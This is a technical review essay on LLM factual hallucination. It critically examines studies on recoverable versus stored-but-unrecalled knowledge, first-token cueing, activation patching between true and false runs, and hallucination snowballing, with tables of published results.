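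The first test is much better evidence that the model stores the answer than a probability mass of 0.2, since the model has written the whole answer. But besides changing the wording, the second test drops two of the three worked examples, and the Alice-and-Bob preamble arguably asks the model to answer as a weaker student. The school-project preamble avoids that objection, and the model still makes confident errors with it.

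The grading method also affects how many errors are counted. The original rule required an exact match, and the researchers found that it rejected some synonyms and slight variants. They used strict filters to remove doubtful cases, which cut the number of apparent errors by 10 to 45%, but some doubtful cases remain even among their six published examples. Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, a tuned Gemma model first named June Lockhart, the gold answer, and then Molly Parker with a probability of 0.89. Lockhart played the part in the 1960s series and Parker in the 2018 remake. Another supposed error is "species richness", which is the correct term for the measure of how many species live in an area.

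### Sorting errors by knowledge and certainty

The later classification in *HACK* applies the same approach to all errors and gives each combination a name.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model can give the right answer | certainty misalignment | hesitation |
| Model never gives the right answer | uninformed guess | informed hedging |

A model "knows" a fact if it gives the gold answer in all six attempts, and doesn't know it if it never gives that answer. The researchers excluded the 3% to 5% of questions that a model answered correctly in only some attempts. They then tried more ordinary preambles, including plain requests for accuracy. Models got 3.7% to 13.9% of known questions wrong, depending on the model, dataset and preamble. For example, Llama-3.1-8B correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when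 the prompt asked for truthful and accurate responses.

On average, 9 to 43% of the errors on known questions had high certainty, but these errors were a small share of all answers to those questions. With realistic preambles, Mistral-7B got 4.9% of known TriviaQA questions wrong, and about 18% of those errors had high certainty, measured by first-token probability. High-certainty errors therefore made up about 0.9% of the known questions. The same calculation gives about 3.6% for Natural Questions.

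Simhi and colleagues checked the knowledge labels with the attention-head shift from Inference-Time Intervention. It corrected 13 to 21% of errors on questions labeled known and 5 to 7% of errors on those labeled unknown. This supports the division between known and unknown, since the shift can't supply missing facts. But the shift may also work partly by undoing the effect of the preamble, which was needed only to produce the errors on known questions. Labeling by six attempts will also miss stored answers that the model rarely gives.

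Far more errors count as failures of access under a more lenient test. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, class an error as recoverable if at least one rewording, change of instruction or change of decoding settings produces the right answer. With about ten rewordings, 62% of the errors by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA were recoverable.

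However, one success in many attempts can be luck. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing right on each of ten independent attempts, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. On a typical recoverable question, Gemma answered only 17% of the 30 rewordings correctly, and Llama 13%. Kim and colleagues checked that the rewordings didn't give hints that made the gold answer more probable, but this check doesn't rule out guessing.

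The label does predict which errors are easier to correct. Given only the original question, seven existing methods based on model uncertainty corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected and 4% of the persistent ones. The model may have stored the facts needed to correct the recoverable errors, but guessing would also explain the difference, because having the model answer again is more likely to succeed when it sometimes gives the right answer anyway.

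## Giving the model the first token of the answer

The most direct way to change a decoding path is to write the first token of the right answer into the model's response and let the model continue. Sok and colleagues call this First-Token Cueing. In 13 of 16 open models, it corrected 40 to 50% of the wrong answers to English questions, with the weights and the question unchanged. The token also reveals part of the answer, so some of these corrections are probably guesses. Two other tests suggest that guessing doesn't explain all the corrections, but they don't show how many of the corrected answers the models had stored.

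### Branching over first tokens

An earlier method varied the first token without using the correct answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) took a model's ten most probable first tokens and continued greedily from each. When asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, Google's PaLM-2 Large answered "odd" under ordinary greedy decoding. Starting from the fourth most probable first token, it wrote "1964, an even year", which is correct. The weights held the birth year, but the greedy answer did not include it.

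To choose among the ten paths, the method averaged the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position in the final answer. The average gap was 0.12 for the greedy answer about Cage and 0.95 for the one that mentioned 1964. Choosing the path with the largest gap raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on such questions from 57%, close to chance, to 95%. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 63.2%, and Mistral-7B's rose from 9.9% to 25.1%. A majority vote over ten ordinary samples reached only 40.6% for PaLM-2 Large and 12.9% for Mistral-7B, because most samples began in much the same way.

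The gap is harder to use when an answer can take many forms. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended the method to such questions in *GCoT-Decoding* by grouping answers with similar meanings. They also found that the top few starts often lead to nearly the same wrong answer, so they chose starts spaced increasingly far apart in the ranking (first, second, third, fifth, eighth and so on).

In mathematics, the first token is usually an opener such as "First" or "Let", and most openers work. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to begin GSM8K solutions with its 20th most probable token, which was about 50,000 times less probable than the top token. Accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 85.4%. The first token matters much more in a short factual answer, because it is often already part of a name.

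### One token of the right answer

In First-Token Cueing, the prompt contains the question, five worked examples and an instruction to give only the answer. A program puts the first token of the dataset's main answer at the start of the response, and the model generates the rest with greedy decoding. This sets the probability of the right opening to 1 in the formula for P(correct | q), which then depends only on how often the model can finish the answer from there.

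If the whole answer is a single token, the cue gives it away completely. The main results therefore cover only answers of at least two tokens, which leaves out about a tenth of the English questions. (Even with one-token answers, no model got more than 93% right, because some kept writing and turned "Colorado" into "Colorado River".)

The 16 models come from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and have between 270 million and 72 billion parameters. The English questions come from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, a set of search queries. Another dataset, MKQA, has the same questions in seven languages. A separate language model graded the answers. Its grades matched one researcher's on 93% of 200 responses, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had rejected a correct answer.

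The table covers seven of the models on the English questions. The first column is calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Wrong without the cue | Errors corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 94% | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33% | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 67% | 44.2% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25% | 46.7% | 4.2% |
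| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 85% | 31.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32% | 44.5% | 4.8% |

Only the three weakest models, Gemma 3 270M and 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B, fall below 40%. Larger models make fewer errors, but the cue corrects about the same share of them. Sok and colleagues see this as consistent with Calderon and colleagues' finding that recall, more than storage, limits the largest models. But larger models are also better at guessing a name from its beginning, so the share could stay the same even if the mix of recalled and guessed answers changed.

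Giving the model the first token can turn a right answer into a wrong one, because many answers have several accepted names. The model may have given one of these names without the token, which then makes it start a different name that it can't finish.

Longer cues add less than the first token does. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token alone corrected more errors than all longer prefixes of the answer combined. In the largest model of each family, 15 to 19% of errors remained even when the model was given the complete answer, presumably because the model added something to the answer or the grader was too strict.

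### Where the right token ranked

How often the cue works depends on where the model had ranked the right token. These figures are averages over the 16 models.

| Rank of the right first token | Share of errors | Corrected by the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| 2 to 5 | 21.6% | 65.5% |
| 6 to 50 | 30.0% | 50.7% |
| 51 to 1,000 | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| Below 1,000 | 13.6% | 30.3% |

When the right token already ranked first, the cue changes nothing, so the 5.5% in that row is a rough measure of noise between runs. (The 7.4% of errors that started correctly is well below what Yeom and colleagues found, but they counted the openings of every accepted name.)

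A token ranked below 1,000 has a probability of at most 0.1%, so ordinary sampling would hardly ever pick it. The cue still corrected 30% of those errors. These could be answers that temperature experiments can't detect because the model can complete them but almost never generates their first token. The cue also gives the model the most information in these cases.

The probabilities at the first token also help to predict whether an answer is wrong at all. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, take the 100 most probable tokens there, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute

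confidence = 1 − H ÷ log 100, where H is the entropy of these probabilities

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability, 0.85 if two share it equally and 0.5 if ten do. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the score separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.820. Agreement among ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning, had an AUROC of 0.793, and generating those answers took about eleven times as much computation.

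Sok and colleagues found that first-token entropy gave AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.83 across their models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the second and third tokens were much less informative. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found the same pattern in longer texts based on supplied documents. Entropy distinguished the first token of a false passage from true text with an AUROC near 0.8, but the AUROC for later tokens was barely above 0.5.

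First-token entropy misses confident errors like those that Simhi and colleagues studied, and it doesn't show why a model is uncertain. The model that had stored Margaret Ellery's authorship and the one that hadn't could be equally unsure of the first name.

### When the first token is a single letter

On MKQA, the cue raised accuracy for every model in every language, but by much less in some languages than in others. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 27B.

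| Language | First token is one character | Accuracy without cue | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38% | 43.3% | 20.1 |
| Spanish | 40% | 39.5% | 21.1 |
| Russian | 65% | 38.3% | 6.6 |
| Arabic | 59% | 30.7% | 6.4 |
| Japanese | 60% | 35.2% | 12.8 |
| Chinese | 84% | 34.5% | 9.9 |
| Korean | 91% | 32.3% | 12.4 |

Tokenizers tend to cut text in non-Latin scripts into smaller pieces, so the first token covers less of the answer. How much a single character helps depends on the script. A Korean character is a whole syllable and a Chinese one is often a whole word, but a Cyrillic letter narrows down a Russian name very little. This would explain why the first token helps so little in Russian, even though the model answers Russian questions fairly well without it.

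Comparing tokenizers also suggests that longer first tokens help more. Llama's tokenizer produces a one-letter first token for 56% of the Russian answers, Gemma's for 65% and Qwen's for 88%. The largest Llama, Gemma and Qwen models gain 8.9, 6.6 and 3.7 points respectively, though the models differ in other ways too. In English, the exact-match gain for Qwen2.5 72B rises from 8.1 points when the first token is a single character to 16.6 when it has four or more.

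### What the token gives away

If a cue works better when it reveals more of the answer, it may just be helping the model guess. For example, a model that is asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics and given a "P" can answer Paris without having stored the fact.

In the simplest controls, a random first token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 22.7 points on average. A neutral opening ("Given the question, my answer is:") changed accuracy by less than a point in Llama 3.1 8B. Starting the response for the model therefore doesn't help by itself, but these controls don't measure what the correct first token adds.

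In another control, the two larger Llama models received the most probable wrong first token, and accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points. This is weak evidence that a plausible start is not enough, because the design nearly guarantees a drop. The control can make right answers wrong, but it can correct hardly any wrong ones, since a model that opens with a wrong token usually opens with the most probable one, and the control then supplies the token the model would have produced anyway.

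Even a small hint has a large effect. When Sok and colleagues restricted Llama 3.1 8B's first token to those that begin with the right letter or digit, exact-match accuracy on all the English questions, including those with one-token answers, rose from 50.0% to 60.5%. Giving the model the full first token raised it to 64.9%. A single character out of 36 carries at most about five bits of information, which may be enough to pick out an Olympic host city but is little help in naming one person among millions.

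The same ambiguity appears in a test of vocabulary. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models definitions and kept the words that a model failed to name in 21 attempts. In further attempts, the models produced 11% of the English words without help, 62% when told the first letter, and 5% when told a wrong letter. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been retrieving the word or searching for any word that fits both the definition and the letter, as people do with crosswords. The same kind of hint helped the models produce only 2% of 300 facts outside vocabulary. This may not conflict with the results of Sok and colleagues, because the set included arithmetic, where a first digit presumably helps much less than the start of a name.

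### Errors that reasoning also solves

To answer the objection, Sok and colleagues first checked whether the models could reach the same answers without a cue. They had two Llama models answer each question 16 times, reasoning step by step before each answer, and counted an error as solved if any answer was right.

| Model | Errors solved by reasoning | Of these, corrected by the cue | Other errors corrected by the cue |
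|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 60% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 61% | 34% |

Reasoning also corrected 77% of the errors that the cue corrected in the smaller model, and 62% in the larger one. So the models could have produced most of these answers without the cue.

But the overlap doesn't rule out guessing. When a question has few plausible answers, a model can easily guess right at least once in 16 tries and can easily finish the answer from its first token, so the two methods would overlap even if the model had stored none of the facts. The paper cites Calderon and colleagues for counting a single right answer as enough, but they required more than half of the gradable answers to be right. The overlap also doesn't cover 23% of the smaller model's corrections and 38% of the larger model's.

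### A right start against a matched wrong one

The other reply concerns first tokens to which a model gives little probability. To find them, Sok and colleagues adapted Wang and Zhou's branching to factual answers. They took the smallest set of first tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, completed each one greedily, and counted the question as solved if any completion was right. This method is an oracle because it uses the gold answer to decide which completion counts.

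In Llama 3.1 8B, the set included a token that could begin the main answer for 43% of the errors. Of these errors, the oracle solved 63% and the cue 54%. Of the other errors, the oracle solved only 25%, presumably through other accepted names, while the cue solved 40%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the oracle solved 23% of these other errors and the cue 45%. So the cue leads the model to some correct answers that it would not reach from any of its own likely first tokens.

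The first token could also produce that advantage by leaking the answer. If so, tokens that begin only one answer in the dataset should help most. But when the correct first token was outside the set, the smaller model's cued accuracy exceeded the oracle's by 8 points for these unique tokens and by 15 to 16 points for tokens shared by 2 to 20 answers. This counts against a simple leak, though unique tokens may belong to rarer names that the model knows less well.

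The crossed-cue control tests the leak more directly, using only questions whose correct first token is not in the set. Suppose the answer to one question is Paris and the answer to another is London. The model answers each question twice, once starting with the first token of "Paris" and once with the first token of "London". If the token only supplies information, the model should continue from a wrong first token as confidently as from the right one, provided that both tokens suggest the right kind of answer and were about equally probable beforehand.

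The researchers therefore paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a person, place or date, and compared first tokens whose probabilities differed by a factor of at most 2.7. Each token is right for one question in the pair and wrong for the other. This cancels out effects specific to a token, such as the tendency of "Leon" to continue as "Leonardo" whatever the question. They measured confidence as the negative average entropy of the continuation, so lower entropy means more confidence.

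The last three columns give exact-match accuracy without a cue, with whichever start the model continued more confidently, and with the right start.

| Model | More confident after the right start | No cue | More confident start | Right start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 15.3% | 25.3% | 30.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.0% | 26.9% | 29.5% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.2% | 11.6% | 25.3% | 31.1% |
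| Gemma 3 12B | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.8% | 34.2% |

Both the correct and the wrong first token changed the answer on most questions, the wrong one slightly more often, so a changed answer is not evidence of recognition. The models' confidence is better evidence, because on that measure all four scored well above the 50% expected by chance. The type of answer, the prior probability of the first token and effects specific to particular tokens can't explain this result.

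The preference is modest, though. If the model always favoured the right start on some questions and split evenly by chance on the rest, the first group would make up only 20 to 33% of the total. Some of those questions may reflect a looser association than the fact itself. The type "place" covers both countries and rivers, and a model may continue "P" more confidently because Paris suits a question about the year 1900. Using narrower types lowered the share of pairs favouring the right starts in Llama 3.1 8B only from 72% to 69%, so the broad categories explain little of the preference. A match in period or nationality could still explain some of it.

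### Searching for the start without the answer

If models favour correct first tokens, a program might find those tokens without being given the answer. Sok and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B. For each letter from A to Z and each digit, they took the most probable first token beginning with that character and completed it greedily, which gave 36 candidate answers per question. They used the model's probabilities to choose one. For comparison, they ran beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the most probable. The figures are exact-match accuracy on all 13,635 English questions.

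| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |
| Majority vote over 16 samples | 51.6% |
| 36 starts, most probable whole answer | 52.2% |
| Beam search | 53.0% |
| 36 starts, most probable continuation | 45.7% |
| Any of the 36 candidates correct | 64.2% |

The candidates included a right answer for 64.2% of questions, nearly the accuracy with the full cue, but the model seldom selected it over a wrong greedy answer. This is because, when greedy decoding had begun with the wrong character, the right character's continuation had lower entropy than that of the model's first choice in only 40% of cases, although it was below the median of the other 35 in 83%. Scoring the continuation alone, without the probability of its first token, corrected more of these errors but replaced so many right answers with wrong ones on other questions that overall accuracy fell.

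This doesn't contradict the crossed-cue control, which compared two starts that were about equally probable. In the search, the right start also has to be chosen over one to which the model already gives a higher probability. Sok and colleagues think that choosing it will take evidence from outside the model, such as a retrieved document.

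## Resampling one prompt and transplanting hidden states

Sampling the same prompt many times changes the decoding path without giving the model extra information, whereas supplying the first token of the right answer reveals part of that answer. The weights, the question and the hidden states before the first sampled token are the same each time, so if the model gives both true and false answers, only the sampled tokens can explain the difference.

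Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, used this design and found that 27 of 61 prompts produced both true and false answers. Moving hidden states between the true and false runs spoiled true answers much more often than it repaired false ones. Akarlar concludes that false answers behave like an attractor, a state that a system enters easily and leaves with difficulty. The sampling result is sound, but the attractor interpretation has little support because the test of spoiled answers has no matching control and the prompts involved usually produce false answers anyway.

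### Twenty answers to one prompt

Akarlar drew 20 continuations of each prompt from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 28 layers, at temperature 0.7. A program searched each continuation for listed words and marked it true, false or neither. A prompt counts as split if at least two of its continuations were marked true and at least two were marked false. The last three columns are calculated from the published counts.

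| Type of prompt | Prompts | Split | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 14 | 4 | 16% | 23% | 61% |
| False premise | 14 | 12 | 34% | 50% | 17% |
| Invented entity | 22 | 8 | 9% | 89% | 2% |
| Common misconception | 3 | 1 | 82% | 12% | 7% |
| Several facts combined | 4 | 0 | 91% | 0% | 9% |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2 | 55% | 9% | 36% |

(The paper's own summary has 13 split prompts with false premises, which would make 28 in total, but its list of individual prompts has 12.)

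Only the four factual prompts test recall in the usual sense, and all four ask for a capital. For Myanmar, the model gave the right answer, Naypyidaw, 3 times and a wrong one, such as Yangon, 17 times. It gave 13 right and 4 wrong answers for Kazakhstan, 2 right and 15 wrong for Tanzania, and 8 right and 7 wrong for Ivory Coast. All four countries have moved their capital since 1970, so the capital is a different city in older training text. Naypyidaw is hard to guess, so even three correct answers are good evidence that the weights store it, and the difference between those three answers and the 17 wrong ones is a path effect.

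The other split prompts are weaker evidence about stored facts. A prompt such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," tests whether the model objects to the premise. One continuation marked false mentions the river's effect on climate, which is reasonable to say about the Amazon. Eight of the split prompts are about invented entities, such as the "Krasnov Effect in quantum mechanics." The weights can't hold facts about these, so Akarlar's argument that the model has the relevant knowledge because it sometimes answers correctly can't apply to them.

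The word search also failed to classify 61% of the continuations of factual prompts, including 17 of 20 for a prompt about the 23rd US president.

### What the prompt fixes and what the draw decides

To find when true and false runs diverge, Akarlar saved up to six of each per split prompt and compared their average next-token distributions using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was zero before the first token was sampled and between 0.12 and 19.25 afterwards. In 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, it passed the chosen threshold of 0.5 after a single token. Akarlar interprets this as a sudden commitment to truth or falsehood.

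Both results largely follow from the design. The same prompt always produces the same first distribution, so the divergence has to start at zero. After the model samples the first token, the runs contain different text, and the first tokens of "Naypyidaw" and "Yangon" need different continuations. Two groups of true runs that opened with different words would also diverge. Splitting the true runs at random and measuring the divergence between the halves would show how much of the jump is related to truth.

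Bigelow and colleagues measure commitment more directly. At each position, they try several alternative tokens, sample many continuations from each, and compare how often each outcome follows. On the Myanmar prompt, this would show how often an answer that opens like "Yangon" still ends up right. If that almost never happens, the commitment may be only the result of having begun to write the wrong name.

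Akarlar also trained a probe to predict each prompt's rate of false answers from the hidden state at the prompt's last token, before the model sampled any answer. The correlation between predicted and actual rates reached 0.776 at layer 15. Shuffling the rates among the prompts gave a correlation above 0.357 only 1% of the time.

The hidden states over the prompt determine the probability of each outcome, and random sampling determines which one occurs. The probe may not detect anything about a particular fact, however. Within each prompt type, the correlation was −0.05 for invented entities, −0.20 for false premises and 0.45 for factual prompts, none of them statistically significant. Based on the published counts, predicting each prompt's rate as the average of the other prompts of its type would give a correlation of 0.84, which is higher than the probe's. The probe may only be detecting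 false premises and unfamiliar names.

Other studies, with better controls, have predicted success before an answer begins or early in it. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used 444 programming tasks and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A probe on the last prompt token predicted whether the code would be correct with an AUROC of 0.881, or 0.842 after removing the linear effect of prompt length. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. But a probe at that token can still succeed by detecting task difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states early in a model's reasoning added little when comparing across questions once question difficulty was taken into account, but could still separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A probe at the last prompt token cannot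 do this, because all samples from the same prompt have the same state there.

### Moving states between true and false runs

Akarlar then used activation patching on eight split prompts. Each trial copied the hidden state at one layer and one token position between a true run and a false run of the same prompt, either from true to false to test correction or from false to true to test corruption. Akarlar graded the results with the same word search. The main experiment patched the position of the first generated token at each of the 28 layers, with three trials per prompt, or 24 trials per layer in each direction.

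| Test | Outcome counted | Best layer | Average of 28 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | true answer | 33.3% | 16.0% |
| Corruption | false answer | 87.5% | 68.5% |
| False run, state from a true run of another prompt | true answer | 12.5% | – |
| False run, state from another false run | true answer | 12.5% | – |
| New sample, no patch | true answer | 10.4% | – |

(The last three rows are controls and have one figure each.)

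In a further test at layer 20, patching one token corrected 12.5% of false runs and patching four in a row corrected 33.3%. Akarlar compares this to climbing out of a deep basin, where one push is not enough.

With 24 trials, one trial changes a rate by about 4 percentage points, and each peak is the highest of 28 rates. If the true correction rate were 16% at every layer, at least one layer would reach 33.3% about 55% of the time. If the true corruption rate were 68.5% at every layer, at least one would reach 87.5% about 58% of the time. The rates vary between layers no more than chance would produce. The reported significance of the best correction rate (p = 0.025 against unpatched samples) isn't adjusted for picking the best layer, and Akarlar describes the layer results as exploratory.

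Repeated measurements also vary. The same patch, at layer 20 and the first generated token, appears three times in the paper's experiments and corrected 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% of false runs. Its corruption rate was 87.5% in one experiment and 58.3% in another. The averages over all layers are therefore more reliable than the peaks, and the average correction rate of 16% is close to that of the controls.

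### How often would the answer be false anyway?

All the controls measure how often answers come out true, and none starts from a true run. The corruption rate should be compared with the share of new samples that come out false. Akarlar instead compares it with the share that come out true, noting that even the lowest corruption rate, 54.2%, is five times that baseline.

The published counts give a rough idea of that share. Across all 27 split prompts, 32% of samples were true and 55% were false. The eight patched prompts probably went wrong more often, since only 10.4% of their new samples were true. For the eight split prompts with the fewest true answers, 16% of answers were true and 74 to 81% were false, depending on how a tie for eighth place is broken. If the patched prompts were similar, patching gave about the same results as starting again would, with an average of 16% true answers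 in one direction and 68.5% false answers in the other.

The patches still appear to have disturbed the true runs, which would have stayed true if left alone. But the results don't show that a state from a false run does more damage than any other state. Two controls would test this: inserting a state from another true run of the same prompt, and inserting one from an unrelated prompt.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) found hidden-state patches that led models to the right answer on school mathematics problems. As a control, they replaced the inserted states with random vectors of the same length. Only 20.7% of those patches still worked, so most of the successes depended on what the states contained.

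Another useful test would be to repeat Akarlar's experiment on prompts that the model usually answers correctly, such as the one about Kazakhstan. Corruption should still be easier than correction if falsehood itself is the attractor, but correction should be easier if a disturbed run just returns to the model's usual answer.

Results from mathematics suggest that a model can settle on a right answer as firmly as on a wrong one. In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) sampled 24 solutions per problem and grouped them by final answer, calling each group a basin. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the largest group had the right answer on 94.5% of problems. On another 2.7%, the right answer was in the second-largest group, so choosing the largest group gave a wrong answer. They also found that hidden-state structure and the coherence of a solution were unreliable signs of correctness.

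### Breaking an answer and repairing one

Even a well-controlled asymmetry could arise without an attractor. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain why breaking a behaviour and restoring it are different tests. Suppose a right answer needs two components, A and B. Spoiling either one breaks the answer, but if both are already wrong, repairing A alone does not restore it. If either component were enough by itself, repairing one would restore the answer and spoiling one would do no harm.

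An obvious second component of Akarlar's false runs is the answer's first token, such as the start of "Yangon", which is already written when the patch is applied and stays in place. The patch also leaves the states at lower layers unchanged, and later tokens can attend to them. To answer correctly, the model would have to abandon the name it had begun and write "Naypyidaw" instead.

Patching four tokens replaces more of these states, which could explain why it corrected 8 of 24 runs instead of 3. It also corrupted more runs, 18 instead of 14. Akarlar also observed that removing a direction associated with false answers from the hidden states didn't prevent false answers, because the signal returned within two or three tokens. The model might have recomputed it from the text already written.

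A true run also keeps its first token, which should help protect it from corruption. The tokens left in place therefore explain the low correction rate better than the high corruption rate. The high corruption rate is more likely due to the answer the model usually gives.

Single patches correct more answers when they are made before the first answer token. Ruscio and Thompson transferred hidden states between wordings at the last position of the prompt, which usually restored the right first token. Mehrafarin and colleagues had a model solve a GSM8K problem step by step, then inserted one hidden state from that solution at the last prompt position of a run that asked for the answer alone. Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of problems when answering directly. Patches from the middle layers gave the right answer 31.4% of the time on average, and for 99.5% of problems at least one of the many patches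 tried worked.

Many of those patches made the model write out its reasoning, so the figures don't measure recall. They do show that replacing one state at one position can change a whole answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) repeats the procedure with greedy decoding, so any change in the answer must come from the inserted state rather than random sampling. Akarlar's test would also benefit from greedy decoding.

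### A point of no return between layers

Akarlar places the commitment to a false answer between tokens, whereas Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, place it between layers, during the computation of a single token. At each layer, they use the logit lens to list the words that best match the hidden state at the last prompt position. To link word v to word w, they find the prompt token that most supports v, replace it with an unrelated one, and measure how much the probability of w falls. This gives a map of word associations for each layer.

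For each map, they compute a Contextual Alignment Score:

CAS = alignment with words that fit the context ÷ alignment with all the listed words

Alignment is the absolute cosine between the hidden state and a word's output vector. In a prompt where "bank" means a riverbank, the alignments might be 0.30 for "river", 0.20 for "water" and 0.10 for "money", so CAS is 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or 0.83. If they change to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.35 in a later layer, CAS falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.50, or 0.30.

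Three layers mark the stages of an error: the onset, where CAS starts a sustained fall; the inversion, where it first drops below 0.8; and the commitment, where it becomes low and stays low. In Qwen3-0.6B, the map for one such prompt centred on the river at layer 15 but had moved towards finance by layers 23 and 27, and the model answered with the financial meaning.

The evidence comes mainly from Racing Thoughts, a dataset in which a small cue determines what an ambiguous word means. For example, a model told that the speaker is in a forest and sees a trunk may still say that the trunk is a car part. Bhatia and colleagues tested four models of 135 million to 1 billion parameters on 750 examples each. The final layer's CAS correlated with error at −0.863. This strong correlation is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from that same final state. A middle-layer score that predicted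 errors equally well would be more informative.

The markers also do not show that recovery was impossible. "Commitment" only means that CAS did not rise again in that run, and none of the experiments included an attempt to raise it. The inversion threshold is also generous, since at 0.79 nearly four fifths of the alignment is still with the right meaning. In another test, language models graded explanations of errors for faithfulness. Distributional Semantics Tracing scored 0.71 on average and the next best method 0.59, but these scores measure the quality of the explanations, not whether an error was reversible.

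One example is closer to factual recall. The prompt describes Elon Ganor, a little-known technology entrepreneur, but words related to Elon Musk dominate the last layer, and the model gives "Musk" a far higher probability than "Ganor". This resembles the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues described.

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, also propose attractors across layers. They average the hidden states from uninformative prompts, such as single words, and define a basin as the region around that average. If each layer in a block reduces a state's distance from the centre by at least a fifth, a state that enters the basin will be at most 11% as far from the centre after ten layers. Information about the question would then be lost. The proof assumes this contraction, so the argument depends on whether it occurs in real layers.

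Cherukuri and Varshney found separate regions for true and false answers on some tasks but not others. Classifying answers by their distance from the average true and false states gave an AUROC of 0.52 for Gemma-2-2B on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and 0.61 on TruthfulQA. For Llama-3.2-1B on MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts, the AUROC was 1.000 at layer 1. A perfect score at such an early layer suggests that the true and false texts differ on the surface, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu found for HaluEval, another of the datasets used here. Cherukuri and Varshney also moved states from true answers towards the average false state and measured the effect with a classifier trained to tell the two groups apart. Moving a state towards the false average would almost automatically raise such a classifier's estimate that the answer is false.

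A model's layers and the random sampling of its output can both contribute to the same error. When Qwen2.5-1.5B answers the Myanmar prompt, its computation before the first sampled token is identical in all 20 runs, so a layer at which the answer becomes fixed can't explain why three runs named Naypyidaw and the others did not. Wrong answers were much more common because the layers and weights favored them, and sampling again can change the answer but not the probabilities.

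## How early errors affect the rest of a long answer

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and the earlier ones stay in the context while the model writes the rest. An early error could therefore cause later errors, even about facts stored in the model's weights. Experiments show that this happens when the later text has to agree with the error. In biographies and similar texts, false claims also become more common towards the end, though this may be mostly because the later details are more obscure.

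### Reasons for a wrong answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set is about whether a number is prime, and the correct answer is always yes. The second is about whether any US senator both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third is about whether a list of 12 flights connects two cities. The correct answer in both of these sets is always no. Justifying a wrong answer in any of the sets requires a specific false claim. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745 (which is actually 9685).

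Over 95% of responses opened with "Yes" or "No", followed by an explanation. When the answer was wrong, the researchers asked the same model about the explanation's false claim in a new session, for instance whether 9677 is divisible by 13.

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims identified | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
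| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 64.1% | 87.0% | 74.3% |

Zhang and colleagues use the term "hallucination snowballing" for cases where a model, after a wrong opening, produces further falsehoods that it would not otherwise produce. Their paper gives 68.6% for ChatGPT on senators, but its counts, 98 of 153, make 64.1%. The 2024 version added LLaMA2-70B-chat, which identified 94% of its own false claims.

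Only the senator questions test stored facts. The flight questions list the flights in the prompt, and testing whether a number is prime takes more computation than a transformer can do before its first token. In response to one senator question, GPT-4 answered "Yes" and named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. In a new session, it correctly answered that Hale's college was Bowdoin. The model had stored the right college, and its opening "Yes" presumably led it to add the wrong one.

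The identification rates may be somewhat too high. The correct answer when checking a false claim is "no", so a model that tends to say no would do well. Mixing in true claims would show how much this tendency raises the rates.

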